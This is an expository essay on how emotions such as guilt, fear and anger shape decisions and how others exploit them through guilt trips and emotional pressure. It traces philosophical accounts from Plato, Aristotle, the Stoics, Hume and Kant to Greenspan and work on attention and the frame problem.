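# Emotions as aids to decision and as levers of influence: guilt, peer pressure and emotional blackmail

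## What an emotion is and what it contributes to a decision

Emotions such as fear, anger, guilt and pride are responses to things that matter to the person who has them, and they play a part in most important decisions. Fear makes a risk hard to ignore. Guilt makes a broken promise uncomfortable to leave alone, often before the person has weighed the pros and cons of acting. Philosophers long treated emotion mainly as a threat to good judgement, but since the 1980s many philosophers and psychologists have argued that people need emotions to decide well.

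Emotions also give other people a way to influence a decision. Someone who can make a friend feel guilty can change what the friend notices and does, which may be bad for the friend. A guilt trip is an attempt to get someone to act by making them feel guilty, usually guiltier than the facts warrant. Peer pressure works through the prospect of a group's disapproval, ridicule or rejection. In emotional blackmail, one person makes affection, goodwill or peace in the relationship depend on the other's compliance.

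### The parts of an emotion

Suppose a hiker rounds a bend and finds a grizzly bear on the path. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) uses this case to separate the parts of an emotion, which occur more or less at once. The hiker makes an appraisal, which is an evaluation, sometimes instant, of what a situation means for oneself. In this case, the appraisal is that the bear is dangerous. The hiker's heart rate and blood pressure rise, the eyes widen and the jaw drops. The hiker has an unpleasant feeling and an urge to run. Attention shifts to the bear from whatever the hiker was thinking about before. Less dramatic emotions have much the same parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a woman who opens her fridge and finds spoiled food. She feels sick, her heart slows, her nose wrinkles, she thinks about how to get rid of the food, and she really doesn't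 want to touch it.

Theorists still disagree about which of these parts is the emotion. William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes, so that people are afraid because they tremble. The usual objection is that the hiker's fear is about the bear, whereas James's theory makes it about the hiker's pulse or about nothing. Other theorists identify emotions with urges to act, which fits fear and anger but doesn't easily explain regret, since nobody can act on the past. A third group says that emotions are evaluations, but has to explain why a person can judge that someone has wronged them and feel no inclination to act. Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, proposes that an emotion must be about something specific, matter to the person, feel good or bad, be conscious and resist being switched off at will. Ortony deliberately leaves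 out bodily changes and facial expressions, because the quiet satisfaction of solving a hard puzzle may come with neither. Ortony also quotes a rival definition from Peter Walla and colleagues, who define an emotion as an observable behaviour that communicates an inner feeling. That definition would exclude satisfaction that never shows.

We can explain how guilt trips affect decisions without settling this argument, because the parts of an emotion tend to occur together. Someone who gets another person to appraise a situation as shameful or dangerous will usually set off the urge and the shift of attention as well.

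### What an emotion is about, and two ways it can succeed

The object of an emotion is what the emotion is about, such as the dog one fears or the promise one feels guilty for breaking. Ortony uses objects to distinguish emotions from moods. When a bill fails, someone's disappointment is about the bill's failure. The failure may also put them in a gloomy mood, but that mood affects how they see everything and isn't about the bill.

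Each kind of emotion also presents its object as having a particular feature. Fear presents its object as dangerous, anger presents its object as a slight, and guilt presents what one has done as a wrong for which one is to blame. An emotion is fitting when its object really has the feature. A swimmer's fear of a shark alongside is fitting. If the shark is actually a realistic, remote-controlled replica, the fear isn't fitting, although it is reasonable given the swimmer's evidence.

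Fittingness is also a matter of degree. Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, argues that an emotion must be in proportion to its object, and gives the example of a woman who commits a minor faux pas somewhere and decides she can never go back. She has something to be embarrassed about, but her embarrassment is excessive. Mason also claims that proportion applies to attention and motivation as well as judgement. A man who correctly sees a danger as mild would still be overreacting if he could think of nothing else and was desperate to get away from it. Similarly, a person who forgot a friend's birthday has something to feel guilty about, but a week of misery over it would be unfitting, and so would a readiness to do whatever the friend asks.

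An emotion can also succeed by being strategically rational, which means that it leads a person to act in ways that serve their interests, whether or not the emotion is fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer who wants to return used merchandise but has lost the receipt. He flies into a rage at the clerk, who gets frightened and gives in. His anger is unfitting, because the clerk neither slighted him nor appeared to, but it gets him what he wanted. A fitting emotion can also work against a person's interests. A job applicant who gets angry at an insulting interviewer may be right about the insult but will probably still not get the job.

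Mason makes the same point with a demon who threatens to torture you unless you admire something that isn't admirable. Admiring it would be very useful, but the thing would be no more admirable than before. Moral assessment is separate from both usefulness and merit. A recently widowed parent, for example, might have reason to hold back some of the grief that the loss merits, for the sake of the children.

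The refund story involves a second emotion, the clerk's fear, which the example doesn't address. That fear produces a result that suits the customer. The result ends an ugly scene, but the clerk may have to answer for the refund, so it is doubtful that it suits the clerk too. An emotion can therefore serve the interests of someone other than the person who feels it, and guilt trips depend on this.

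### Emotions that persist against belief

Checking the facts often helps a person deal with unfitting guilt or fear. In Ortony's example, anger at someone who broke a promise can vanish when one learns that a horrible accident prevented them from keeping it. But emotions don't always follow beliefs. Many people who believe that flying is safe remain afraid of it, and visitors to a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon may feel terror while fully accepting that it will hold them. Philosophers call such emotions recalcitrant.

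According to Ortony, correcting a belief isn't enough to end the fear. As the plane gets ready for take-off, the nervous flyer comes to believe that nothing bad will happen but can't stop thinking that it might, and that thought keeps the fear going.

If an emotion is simply a judgement, then a frightened flyer who believes the plane is safe judges both that it is dangerous and that it isn't, which seems too harsh a description. Some philosophers therefore compare emotions to perceptions. A safe plane can feel dangerous to someone who knows it is safe, just as a pencil standing in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. The philosopher Bennett Helm has objected that this comparison understates how irrational the flyer is. Seeing the pencil as bent isn't irrational, whereas fear pushes the flyer to act on a danger that the flyer doesn't believe in. Helm seems right that the push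 to act makes a difference, and other people can also use that push to influence someone. A person who is quite sure of having done nothing wrong may still feel guilty, and give way in order to stop feeling it.

### Emotions that come from the decision and emotions that come from elsewhere

*Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, distinguishes emotions by their source. An integral emotion arises from the decision itself, as when anxiety about a risky investment leads someone to pick a safer one. An incidental emotion carries over from something unrelated to the decision. For instance, someone angered by one situation can be quicker to blame people who had nothing to do with it, usually without noticing.

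Integral emotions can mislead people, as incidental ones can. A traveller who is afraid to fly may drive instead, although driving the same distance is far more likely to kill them. The guilt in a guilt trip is also integral, because it is about what the person is deciding.

For incidental emotions, the evidence depends a lot on the kind of decision. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, matched all juvenile court decisions in one US state between 1996 and 2012 with the results of a prominent college football team. Judges handed down longer sentences in the week after an unexpected loss. Unexpected wins had no effect, nor did losses in games that had been expected to be close. Nobody measured how the judges felt, so the emotion is an inference, but the effect was larger among judges who had graduated from the team's university, as one would expect if disappointment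 were the cause. The longer sentences fell mainly on Black defendants.

Experiments on gambling have found weaker effects of emotion. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, showed 186 students a nature film, a frightening scene from *The Shining* or news footage about mad cow disease, then asked them to value lotteries with a £12 prize. The upsetting clips changed only men's valuations, and the amount of fear students reported didn't predict how they valued the lotteries. In *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), an experiment with 7,000 participants, film clips strongly shifted people's emotions but had no detectable effect on the risks they took when money was at stake.

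For financial risk-taking, the large null result should carry more weight than a small study that found an effect in only one sex. It is weaker evidence about the judges, who were deciding how severely to punish someone, because anger is more closely related to punishment than to financial risk. It is reasonable to conclude that emotions unrelated to a decision sometimes affect it, but not to assume that they always do.

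### What emotions do in a decision

Pfister and Böhm (2008), in *The multiplicity of emotions*, think that anyone making a decision has to meet several different requirements, and that different emotional mechanisms help with each. They propose four functions: information, speed, relevance and commitment. They reject the picture, suggested by talk of emotions "leaking into" decisions, of an unemotional process that feelings disturb from outside.

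Emotions give a decision-maker information about pleasure and pain. Someone choosing between a gamble and a safe sum compares the options by imagining how winning or losing would feel. The person needn't feel much at the time, because the comparison relies on a belief about a future feeling, which psychologists call an anticipated emotion. Expecting to feel guilty can therefore influence a choice before the person feels any guilt.

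Speed matters because an opportunity can pass, or a danger can cause harm, while a person is still deciding. Fear and disgust can make someone back away from a threat before they have properly started to deliberate. Bodily cravings also speed up decisions, though the benefit is less obvious. For example, a person with an overwhelming desire for a chocolate bar quickly decides to eat it.

Pfister and Böhm use "relevance" to mean that an emotion directs attention to the aspects of a situation that bear on the person's own concerns. When a colleague brags about getting a paper into the best journal, one listener feels envy and another admiration, so they notice and do different things. Regret and disappointment both follow a bad outcome, but regret draws attention to one's own choice and brings a wish to undo it, while disappointment brings a wish to get away and blame bad luck. Pfister and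 Böhm don't claim that attention guided by emotion is always wise. People torment themselves over consequences that no one could have foreseen, and someone with no stake in the matter may see it more clearly.

Commitment is the function that bears most directly on guilt. Pfister and Böhm take their example from the economist Robert Frank. A business owner could open a branch in another town but couldn't monitor its manager. If the manager is honest, each of them gains $1,000. If the manager cheats, the manager gains $1,500 and the owner loses $500. A manager who cares only about money will cheat, so the owner, expecting this, never opens the branch and neither gains anything. Now suppose that cheating would make the manager feel guilty, and that the guilt would be as bad as losing $10,000. Cheating is then worth $1,500 − $10,000 = −$8,500 to the manager, while honesty is worth $1,000, so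 the branch can open. Any guilt worse than losing $500 would be enough to make honesty the better choice for the manager.

The story holds only if the owner can tell which managers would feel guilty. Frank argues that moral emotions produce signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing. The signs aren't fully reliable, and Pfister and Böhm accept that some cheats will prosper.

In Frank's example, the manager's guilt would be fitting, and the manager ends up better off for being prone to it. The same arithmetic applies when the guilt is undeserved and only the other party gains. Suppose a colleague asks Mara to cover a weekend shift, and she has made no promise to help. Counting everything that matters to her, saying yes would leave her 30 points worse off than saying no, so without emotional pressure she refuses. The points are illustrative and nobody could measure them, but they give a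 rough idea of how much emotional pressure it would take to change her answer. If feeling bad about refusing made that option more than 30 points worse for her, she would do better to say yes, although the shift itself would be no more attractive.

The colleague could try to change Mara's mind by offering her good reasons, which is rational persuasion, or by using force or a threat too serious for her to reasonably resist, which is coercion. Manipulation can be provisionally defined as any objectionable influence between the two, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) also distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion.

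## Emotion in practical reasoning from Plato to the present

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, and philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether emotions belong in it. Each account of how an emotion affects a choice also implies something about how another person could interfere with that choice, although only some philosophers made this explicit.

### Plato and the thirsty man

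Plato, in *Republic*, written around 375 BC, argues that the soul (roughly, the mind) has three parts: reason, spirit and appetite. Socrates presents the argument in Book IV, and its first half goes like this:

1. One thing can't do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same part of itself and in relation to the same thing.
2. Wanting something and rejecting it are opposites, like pulling and pushing.
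3. Thirst is a desire for drink. It isn't a desire for good drink, or for any particular sort of drink.
4. Some thirsty people refuse to drink, because they have worked out that they shouldn't.
5. So whatever in them wants to drink is different from whatever refuses.

An archer is an apparent counterexample to the first premise. He seems to push the bow away and draw it closer at the same time, but one hand pushes and the other pulls. Plato thinks that the thirsty man is similar, because one part of him wants to drink and another part refuses. The third premise is needed because, if thirst were a desire for good drink, a man who learned that the water was bad for him would change his mind and stop wanting it, without any conflict. Plato thinks that the man is still thirsty. He calls the part that calculates "reason" and the part that feels thirst, hunger and lust "appetite".

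Plato uses the story of Leontius to show that anger is not a kind of appetite. Leontius was walking up from the port of Athens when he noticed some corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look and was disgusted with himself for wanting to. He covered his head for a while, but then he ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open and told his eyes to take their fill. Leontius is angry at his own desire, so the anger and the desire must belong to different parts of the soul. The anger can't belong to reason either, since small children are full of rage long before they can reason. Plato calls this third part spirit.

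Leontius also seems to be a case of akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. In other dialogues Socrates denies that anyone does this. Bobonich argues in *Agency in Plato's Republic* that the *Republic* accepts akrasia, even when the person holds the contrary judgement while acting.

Plato describes spirit as reason's natural ally. His evidence is that anger depends on who we think is in the right. A man who believes that someone has wronged him will put up with hunger and cold to get justice, until reason calls him off as a shepherd calls off a dog. A decent man who believes he is in the wrong can't get angry, even if the person he has wronged makes him go hungry. Singpurwalla, in *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato’s Republic*, explains this by saying that spirit wants a person to look honourable to themselves and to others. People get their idea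 of what is honourable partly from reasoning, so spirit can enforce reason's conclusions. But Plato says that a bad upbringing can corrupt spirit, and even Odysseus has to restrain himself from attacking his disloyal maids too early. Some interpreters therefore think that spirit acts on an incomplete evaluation. Odysseus is right that the maids have insulted him, but his anger takes no account of whether this is the time to respond.

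Plato's decent wrongdoer seems easy to exploit, though Plato doesn't say so. Anger normally helps people resist bad treatment. Persuading a decent man that he is in the wrong, whether or not he is, removes that resistance, and the better his character, the better this works.

Alasdair MacIntyre objected in 1966 to Plato's argument that conflicting desires show the soul has parts. Nobody can both drink and not drink at once, but a person can want to do both without contradiction. Conflict would then show only that two desires can't both be satisfied, not that the soul has parts. Barry and Nally, in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, try to defend Plato's argument. In outline, they reason that a soul does what it wants to do unless something interferes. A soul without parts contains nothing that could interfere, so it would act on both desires at once, which is impossible. They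 accept that the simplest version of this reply fails and develop a more complicated one. One objection to the outline is that one desire might interfere with the other without either belonging to a separate part.

McAleer, in *Plato's Republic*, relies on the narrower point that refusing a desire for a reason differs from having two competing desires. If I'm both hungry and tired, the stronger desire will probably win, which shows only that I have two desires. But a smoker who is trying to quit refuses a cigarette for a reason, despite craving it. Plato's argument seems to establish at most that some of our motives respond to reasons against them and others persist regardless. That is a weaker conclusion than Plato wanted, but it is enough to explain how a feeling can move someone who has already decided to ignore it.

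### Poetry and the lower part of the soul

In Book X, Plato applies the divided soul to grief. A good man who has lost his son will feel pain, but he will resist it, more so in front of his equals than when he is alone. Plato objects to giving way to grief because it hinders deliberation just when the man needs it. The man should respond to the loss as a player responds to a throw of the dice, by working out the best move from there. Plato compares someone who can't stop grieving to a child who has fallen over and spends the time clutching the bruise and howling.

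Plato thinks tragic poets make emotions harder to control. He observes that even the best people enjoy watching a hero weep and beat his breast, and admire the poet who moves them most, although they would be ashamed to behave like that at home. They relax their rational control in the theatre because the sorrows belong to somebody else, and they count the pleasure as pure gain. But indulging their pity for other people makes it harder to control when they have troubles of their own. Plato thinks comedy has a similar effect, so a man who laughs at jokes he would be ashamed to make ends up playing the clown in private.

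Plato has no real evidence that exercising an emotion strengthens it. Aristotle later wrote in the *Poetics* that tragedy produces a *catharsis*, or purging, of pity and fear, and many readers have taken this as a reply to Plato. But Plato's remark about the relaxed guard doesn't depend on who is right. A story about someone else's suffering can arouse strong feelings in people who would have been on guard if the storyteller had asked them for something directly.

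### Aristotle: training emotions and arousing them

Plato mostly wanted reason to keep emotion under control. His student Aristotle thought that people could also train their emotions to be right. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that we acquire virtues of character by habit. People who practise facing danger come to feel less afraid of it, whereas throwing a stone in the air ten thousand times won't train it to move upwards. A good-tempered person still gets angry, and Aristotle praises anger at the right people, about the right things and in the right manner. He thinks that too little anger is a fault, as well as too much. He offers no formula for the right amount. It depends on the particular case, and a person has to perceive it.

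On Aristotle's view, a well-trained emotion helps someone see what a situation calls for. An untrained emotion may still respond to reason, but badly. He compares anger to a hasty servant who runs out of the room before hearing the whole order and then gets it wrong, or to a dog that barks at a knock before finding out whether it is a friend.

The main difficulty is discovering that one's emotional training has gone wrong. A man brought up to think that his wife owes him all her attention will feel jealous when she talks to a colleague, and the jealousy will seem to him like an accurate perception. He can't check it just by reconsidering the situation, because the same upbringing shaped how he sees it. Whoever trains a person's emotions therefore has a lasting influence on their choices.

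A speaker can influence people much more quickly. Aristotle begins the *Rhetoric* by attacking teachers of public speaking who concentrate on arousing emotion. He says that moving a judge to anger, envy or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. Yet Book II is a detailed guide to arousing these emotions. Aristotle defines emotions there as feelings that change people in ways that affect their judgements, and that come with pain or pleasure. A judge who feels friendly towards the accused thinks the accused did little or no wrong, and a hostile judge thinks the opposite. To make people angry, a speaker has to know angry people's state of mind, whom they get angry with, and on what grounds.

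Aristotle defines anger as "an impulse, accompanied by pain, to a conspicuous revenge for a conspicuous slight", where the slight is unjustified and concerns oneself or one's friends. A speaker who wants to anger an audience must therefore make them see a slight. It could be contempt, spite, which means thwarting someone's wishes just to stop them getting what they want, or insolence, which means humiliating someone for the pleasure of it. People who are ill, poor or in love are easier to anger, especially if someone makes light of their trouble. Mockery hurts most when it concerns a quality we care about and suspect we lack. We also get angrier with friends than with other people, because we expect friends to treat us well, and a friend who merely fails to notice what we need can seem to be slighting us.

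To calm people down, a speaker tries to reverse the same beliefs. Aristotle recommends presenting the person they are angry with as someone to fear or revere, as a benefactor, as having acted involuntarily, or as very sorry. Timing also helps. The Athenians were angrier with Ergophilus than with Callisthenes, but they acquitted Ergophilus because they had condemned Callisthenes to death the day before. This looks like an early report of an incidental emotion affecting a verdict, though here the defendant benefited.

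Aristotle never directly explains how an emotion changes a judgement, as *The Emotions’ Impact On Audience Judgments And Decision-Making In Aristotle’s Rhetoric* (2010) points out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Judgemental and Non-Judgemental Accounts of Aristotelian Emotions* reconstructs a two-stage process. First, the speaker frightens the audience by drawing their attention to something, such as an approaching enemy. Their fear then makes them less confident and more attentive to risks, which affects how they vote. Some scholars think that, to become afraid, the audience must come to believe that the enemy is a threat. Others think the enemy only has to appear threatening, partly because Aristotle says that animals have emotions and many scholars doubt that he thought animals had beliefs. If the second group is right, a speaker can frighten people without convincing them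 that the threat is real.

The two halves of the *Rhetoric* can be reconciled if Aristotle objects only to emotions that have nothing to do with the case. If the defendant did humiliate the victim, the jury's anger is fitting, and a speaker who arouses it is drawing attention to a relevant fact. This doesn't fully defend the book, because Aristotle's instructions work just as well when the humiliation never happened. He answers that people can misuse any useful thing except virtue, and that the truth is usually easier to prove. The second claim is optimistic about juries, since Aristotle himself complains that they often let friendship, hatred and self-interest obscure their judgement.

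### The Stoics: passion as assent

The Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BC, disagreed with both Plato and Aristotle. They thought that the adult mind has no irrational part, and that a passion is a mistake made by reason itself. Suppose someone insults me. I get an impression that something bad has happened and that it would be appropriate to hit back. I can reject this impression or accept it, which the Stoics called assenting. If I assent, I'm angry. They classified distress and pleasure as assents to the impression that something bad or good is present, and fear and desire as assents to the impression that it is coming.

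The Stoics also thought that nearly all of these judgements are false. A person can use health, money and reputation well or badly, so they concluded that such things aren't really good, and that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. On this view, someone who grieves over lost money is wrong about its value, and even moderate grief would be a mistake. They thought that a wise person would still feel joy, though, and a kind of caution about doing wrong.

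Seneca, a Roman Stoic of the first century, answers the objection that emotions simply happen to us by separating three stages in *On Anger*. The first is an involuntary jolt, like a blush or a shiver when someone splashes you with cold water. Even a brave soldier may turn pale as he puts on his armour. In the second stage, the person accepts the thought that someone has wronged them and that they ought to take revenge. By the third, they want revenge whether or not they ought to have it. Seneca thinks that only the second stage is up to us, and he doesn't count the first as anger. The third stage explains why angry people feel out of control. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, compared them to runners, who choose to run but can't stop the moment they want to.

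The reply works well for blushing. It works less well for the nervous flyer, who believes that the plane is safe but remains afraid for the whole flight, because a first movement is supposed to be brief. Some Stoics said that people in this kind of conflict switch between two judgements too quickly to notice, but they had no independent evidence for this.

Guilt about a real wrong is a much harder case for the Stoics than grief about money. In the *Tusculan Disputations*, Cicero describes how the Athenian politician Alcibiades wept when Socrates convinced him that, for all his noble birth, he was no better than a porter. Alcibiades was distressed about his own lack of virtue, which even a Stoic must agree is bad, so the usual treatment of persuading the sufferer that nothing bad has happened can't help him. Chrysippus could still say, perhaps rightly, that Alcibiades is mistaken in thinking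 that distress is an appropriate response to his faults.

The Stoics understood how their theory bears on influence. Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoicism around AD 100, says in his *Handbook* that your master is whoever has power over the things you want or want to avoid. If I need a friend's approval, the friend can frighten me by threatening to withdraw it. Epictetus's solution is to stop needing it. This would work, but most people would think they had lost an important part of friendship.

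### Hume: reason as the slave of the passions

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), rejects the idea of a conflict between reason and passion. He writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," and gives two main arguments for this view.

Hume's first argument is that reasoning can't move anyone to act unless they already care about something. He thinks that we reason either about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or about causes and effects, and that this is true of both. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay what he owes. Learning that a certain path leads to a well makes no difference to someone who doesn't want water. But if reasoning can't produce an impulse to act by itself, it can't oppose one either, because only a contrary impulse could do that. Hume would say that when the thirsty man refuses to drink, his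 desire to stay well has beaten his desire for water.

The second argument is that a passion doesn't represent anything. Hume says that my anger no more refers to something beyond itself than my being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Only something that represents the world can be false, so a passion can't conflict with the truth. Strictly speaking, we can call a passion unreasonable only when it accompanies a false belief, either that something exists when it doesn't or that some action will get us what we want. I may long for a fruit because I think it's delicious, and if you convince me that it isn't, the longing stops.

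Hume has to explain why people think they experience conflicts between reason and passion. He distinguishes violent passions, such as a burst of rage, from calm ones, such as kindness to children or a general desire for one's own good. Calm passions cause very little feeling, so people mistake them for reason, but they can still be strong. Hume thinks that what we call strength of mind is the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones.

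He draws a practical conclusion about influence. If you want to push someone into doing something, it is usually better to work on their violent passions than on what people call their reason. You can turn a calm passion into a violent one by changing how the object appears, for example by making it seem closer or describing it in more detail. Hume gives the example of Themistocles, who told the Athenians that he had a secret plan that would greatly benefit them. They had Aristides hear it in private, and when he reported that the plan was very useful but unjust, they rejected it. Hume isn't as impressed by this as most historians had been. He points out that the Athenians only heard about an advantage in general terms, which is much less tempting than a particular advantage that one can picture. (The plan was to burn the other Greeks' ships.)

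The second argument is weaker. Guilt seems to be about something and to present that thing as wrong. Suppose that Mara knows all the facts about the weekend shift, including that she never promised to help, and still feels guilty for refusing. She has no false belief about what exists or about how to get what she wants, so Hume would have to say that her guilt isn't unreasonable. It is more natural to say that her guilt presents her refusal as wrong when it wasn't. The first argument doesn't depend on the second, since someone could accept that all action needs a passion and still think that passions can be mistaken.

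### Kant: sudden feelings and settled obsessions

Immanuel Kant's *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798) separates two things that Hume's "passion" covers. An affect is a sudden feeling that stops a person from reflecting, like water breaking through a dam. A passion is a lasting inclination that reason can hardly control, like a river that digs itself deeper into its bed. Kant's example of an affect is a rich man whose servant breaks a rare crystal goblet. If the man compared this loss with all the other pleasures he can afford, he would hardly care, but he doesn't, and he feels as if his whole happiness were gone. Kant thinks passions are worse, because someone with a passion uses reflection and planning to pursue it.

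Affects pass, and they can be quite easy to interrupt. Kant suggests persuading an angry visitor to sit down, since it is difficult to keep shouting from a comfortable chair. Passions give other people a more reliable means of influence. Others can use a man obsessed with honour, power or money for their own purposes, because they know what he can't resist.

Kant saw some use for emotion. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he says that we have a duty to cultivate sympathy, and that we shouldn't avoid places where we will meet the poor and the sick, because sympathy can lead us to help when the thought of duty alone might not. But sympathy can also arise suddenly and prevent reflection, so Kant still needs to explain when a feeling helps a person do their duty and when it overrides their judgment.

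### Judgement theories

In the twentieth century several philosophers, including Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, revived the Stoic idea that emotions are judgements, but generally without the claim that these judgements are nearly always false. On a common reading, my anger at you is my judgement that you have wronged me. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the main argument for this view, which starts from the fact that people can justify their emotions. I can defend my anger by mentioning your insulting tone, but I can't defend the taste of chocolate that way. So an emotion must evaluate its object in a way that a bare sensation doesn't.

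This argument is effective against Hume's second one, but it doesn't show that the evaluation is a judgement. Babies and animals get frightened, though they apparently can't accept or reject propositions. The theory also has to explain judgements of wrongdoing that don't move anyone to act. Solomon replied that the relevant judgements contain a desire, and Nussbaum that they can be non-verbal and full of movement. The encyclopedia's objection, which seems fair, is that using "judgement" this broadly makes the theory trivially true, so that it no longer explains what an emotion is.

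Judgement theories also suggest a demanding test for when an emotion is reasonable, because a judgement should take account of all the evidence a person has. If guilt is the judgement that I have done wrong, I should feel it only if my evidence as a whole supports that conclusion.

### Greenspan: an evaluation and a discomfort

In *Emotions and Reasons* (1988) and later work, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan keeps the idea that emotions involve evaluations but drops the requirement that the person believe them. On her account, an emotion such as fear or guilt contributes two things to a decision.

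It supplies an evaluation, which can serve as a premise. Greenspan borrows the form of the reasoning from Aristotle, whose practical syllogism has a first premise that something is good or bad, a second premise about how to get or avoid it, and an action as its conclusion. If Mara feels guilty at the thought of refusing her colleague, the reasoning might go:

1. Letting my colleague down would be wrong.
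2. If I refuse the shift, I'll let my colleague down.
3. So I'll take the shift.

Her guilt provides the first line. She needn't have argued for it, or even put it into words.

Guilt is also uncomfortable, which is bad for Mara whatever she thinks about the evaluation. This gives her a further reason to do something that would end the discomfort. In decision-theoretic terms, the discomfort changes her payoffs, which is how guilt could tip her towards taking the shift.

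One could object that neither the evaluation nor the discomfort makes emotions very interesting. If the evaluation provides the reason, the emotion gives Mara a good reason only if the evaluation is true, and a belief would have done just as well. If the discomfort provides it, guilt is a reason in the same way that a headache is a reason to stay at home. Greenspan replies with the example of someone who hates discos and is invited to one. The evening would be awful, so they couldn't stand it, and being unable to stand it would make it more awful. The evaluation and the discomfort strengthen each other, and together they are harder to argue with than either alone.

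The discomfort also keeps the evaluation in mind. A moment of anxiety is enough to make a driver who drifts out of lane steer back, without having to think through the consequences of an accident. Ronald de Sousa considers this control over attention the central function of emotions, and Antonio Damasio has proposed a bodily mechanism for something similar.

Greenspan differs most from judgement theorists about when an emotion is reasonable. Suppose you are waiting for medical test results and have no particular grounds for alarm. You might reasonably feel somewhat worried, feel hopeful, or not think about it at all. But you couldn't reasonably believe both that the result will be bad and that it will be good, because the evidence as a whole supports at most one belief about how likely a bad result is. Greenspan thinks an emotion only has to be reasonable from some perspective, meaning in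 relation to a part of the evidence that deserves that much attention. Worry fits the part that includes what the test could find, and hope fits the part that includes your good health so far. Panic wouldn't be reasonable, because no part of your evidence deserves such intense attention.

This allows people some choice about what to feel. In another of Greenspan's examples, a customer with a real complaint lets herself get angry before confronting the shop, by concentrating on how badly it has treated her. She keeps the shop's side of the story at the edge of her attention, where she can return to it if necessary. Her anger is strategically rational, and unlike the rage of the customer without a receipt, it is also about something that really happened. It has to be somewhat difficult to switch off, or it wouldn't get her through the argument.

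The weakness of this account is that it needs a way to tell which parts of the evidence deserve attention, because nearly any emotion will look reasonable from a narrow enough perspective. Greenspan sensibly appeals to how much attention the evidence deserves, but two people who disagree about whether Mara should feel guilty will probably disagree about that too.

It also gives a colleague two ways to put pressure on Mara, a problem that Greenspan takes up in work on manipulation. The colleague could choose the perspective by mentioning that everyone is exhausted and that Mara has no plans, but not that she covered the last two weekends. Everything the colleague says might be true, and some guilt might even be reasonable from that perspective. Or the colleague could make refusing more uncomfortable by sighing and looking hurt. Enough of this would make taking the shift Mara's better option,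 even if she is sure that refusing wouldn't be wrong. A judgement theorist would tell her to correct the judgement, which she has already done. Greenspan's account suggests that she should also turn her attention to the two weekends she has already worked, since that may reduce the discomfort without her giving up a third.

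## How emotions select what a person attends to

Guilt affects what comes to mind as well as how refusing feels, so while Mara feels guilty, she may find it hard to think about the weekends she has already worked. Philosophers use "salience" to mean how strongly something draws a person's attention. Some think that emotions are useful mainly because they make a few things salient, and that without this people would struggle to decide anything.

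### The frame problem

Suppose someone has 10 options, and each option has 20 possible consequences. That makes 200 consequences to examine. If each of those has 20 further consequences, there are 4,000 more, and the step after that adds 80,000. At ten seconds each, examining the first 200 would take about half an hour, and the next 4,000 would take more than eleven hours.

To skip the consequences that don't matter, a person has to know which ones those are, and it seems that they could find out only by examining them. The frame problem is how to tell relevant from irrelevant information without examining all of it.

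The name "frame problem" comes from artificial intelligence research in the 1960s, where it meant something narrower. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, gives the example of a program that telephones someone. Its programmers have to tell it that dialling a number doesn't change the number, or countless other things. Programmers eventually solved this by having programs assume that things stay the same unless something acts on them. The general problem of working out what is relevant remained, and it applies to people too.

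People usually recall the facts they need without noticing, but they sometimes fail. Seager takes a case from the Darwin Awards, a collection of stories about people who died through their own foolishness. A man who cleaned petrol tankers was filling one with water to force out the flammable vapour. When he came back to check the level, it was too dark to see, so he lit a cigarette lighter. He must have known that petrol vapour burns, but he didn't think of it. A little fear would probably have reminded him.

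Suppose that a man with a knife demands your wallet. You could do at least 10 things, including arguing with him and trying to memorise his face. If you considered 10 actions with 20 consequences each, you would have 200 consequences to examine. If you are frightened, you may consider only running away and handing over the wallet, and think of three consequences for each, all to do with getting hurt. You then examine only 6. Guilt can have a similar effect. Someone who remembers at six o'clock that it is a friend's birthday might have 10 ways to spend the evening, but guilt brings to mind the three that would make amends. With four consequences each, that leaves 12 to think about. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how emotions reduce the number of consequences a person considers. The drawback is that the frightened person never looks at the other 194, and one of them might have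 mattered.

### From a cue to a narrower choice

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon explained how an emotion could take control of attention. People have many needs but can attend to only a few things at once. Most needs can wait, so a person can finish a letter before eating, but some are urgent. Simon argued that the mind therefore needs a process that keeps checking for urgent matters and can interrupt whatever the person is doing. He identified emotion with this interruption. The trigger can be an event such as a loud noise, a bodily need such as hunger, or a memory that makes the person anxious. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) group Simon's account with other theories, including John Dewey's, in which emotions arise when goals conflict or are interrupted.

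Together with later work on attention, this gives a rough sequence. Suppose Tom is writing an email at home when he smells smoke. He appraises the smell as a sign of danger, probably before he could put this into words, and stops writing. His attention goes to the smell and stays there, and he sniffs, listens and looks towards the kitchen. He remembers that he left a pan on the stove and where he keeps the fire extinguisher, but not the point he was about to make in the email. He thinks only about checking the kitchen, waking the children and calling the fire brigade. Then he sees that the neighbours have lit a barbecue. His fear subsides, other things come to mind again, and he can go back to the email.

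Simon thought that these interruptions usually help. They can also set off quite elaborate behaviour, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft. But a trigger that is both intense and persistent can keep interrupting the person's response to it, so that they never manage an organised one. A smoke alarm next to Tom's ear might stop him from remembering where the extinguisher is.

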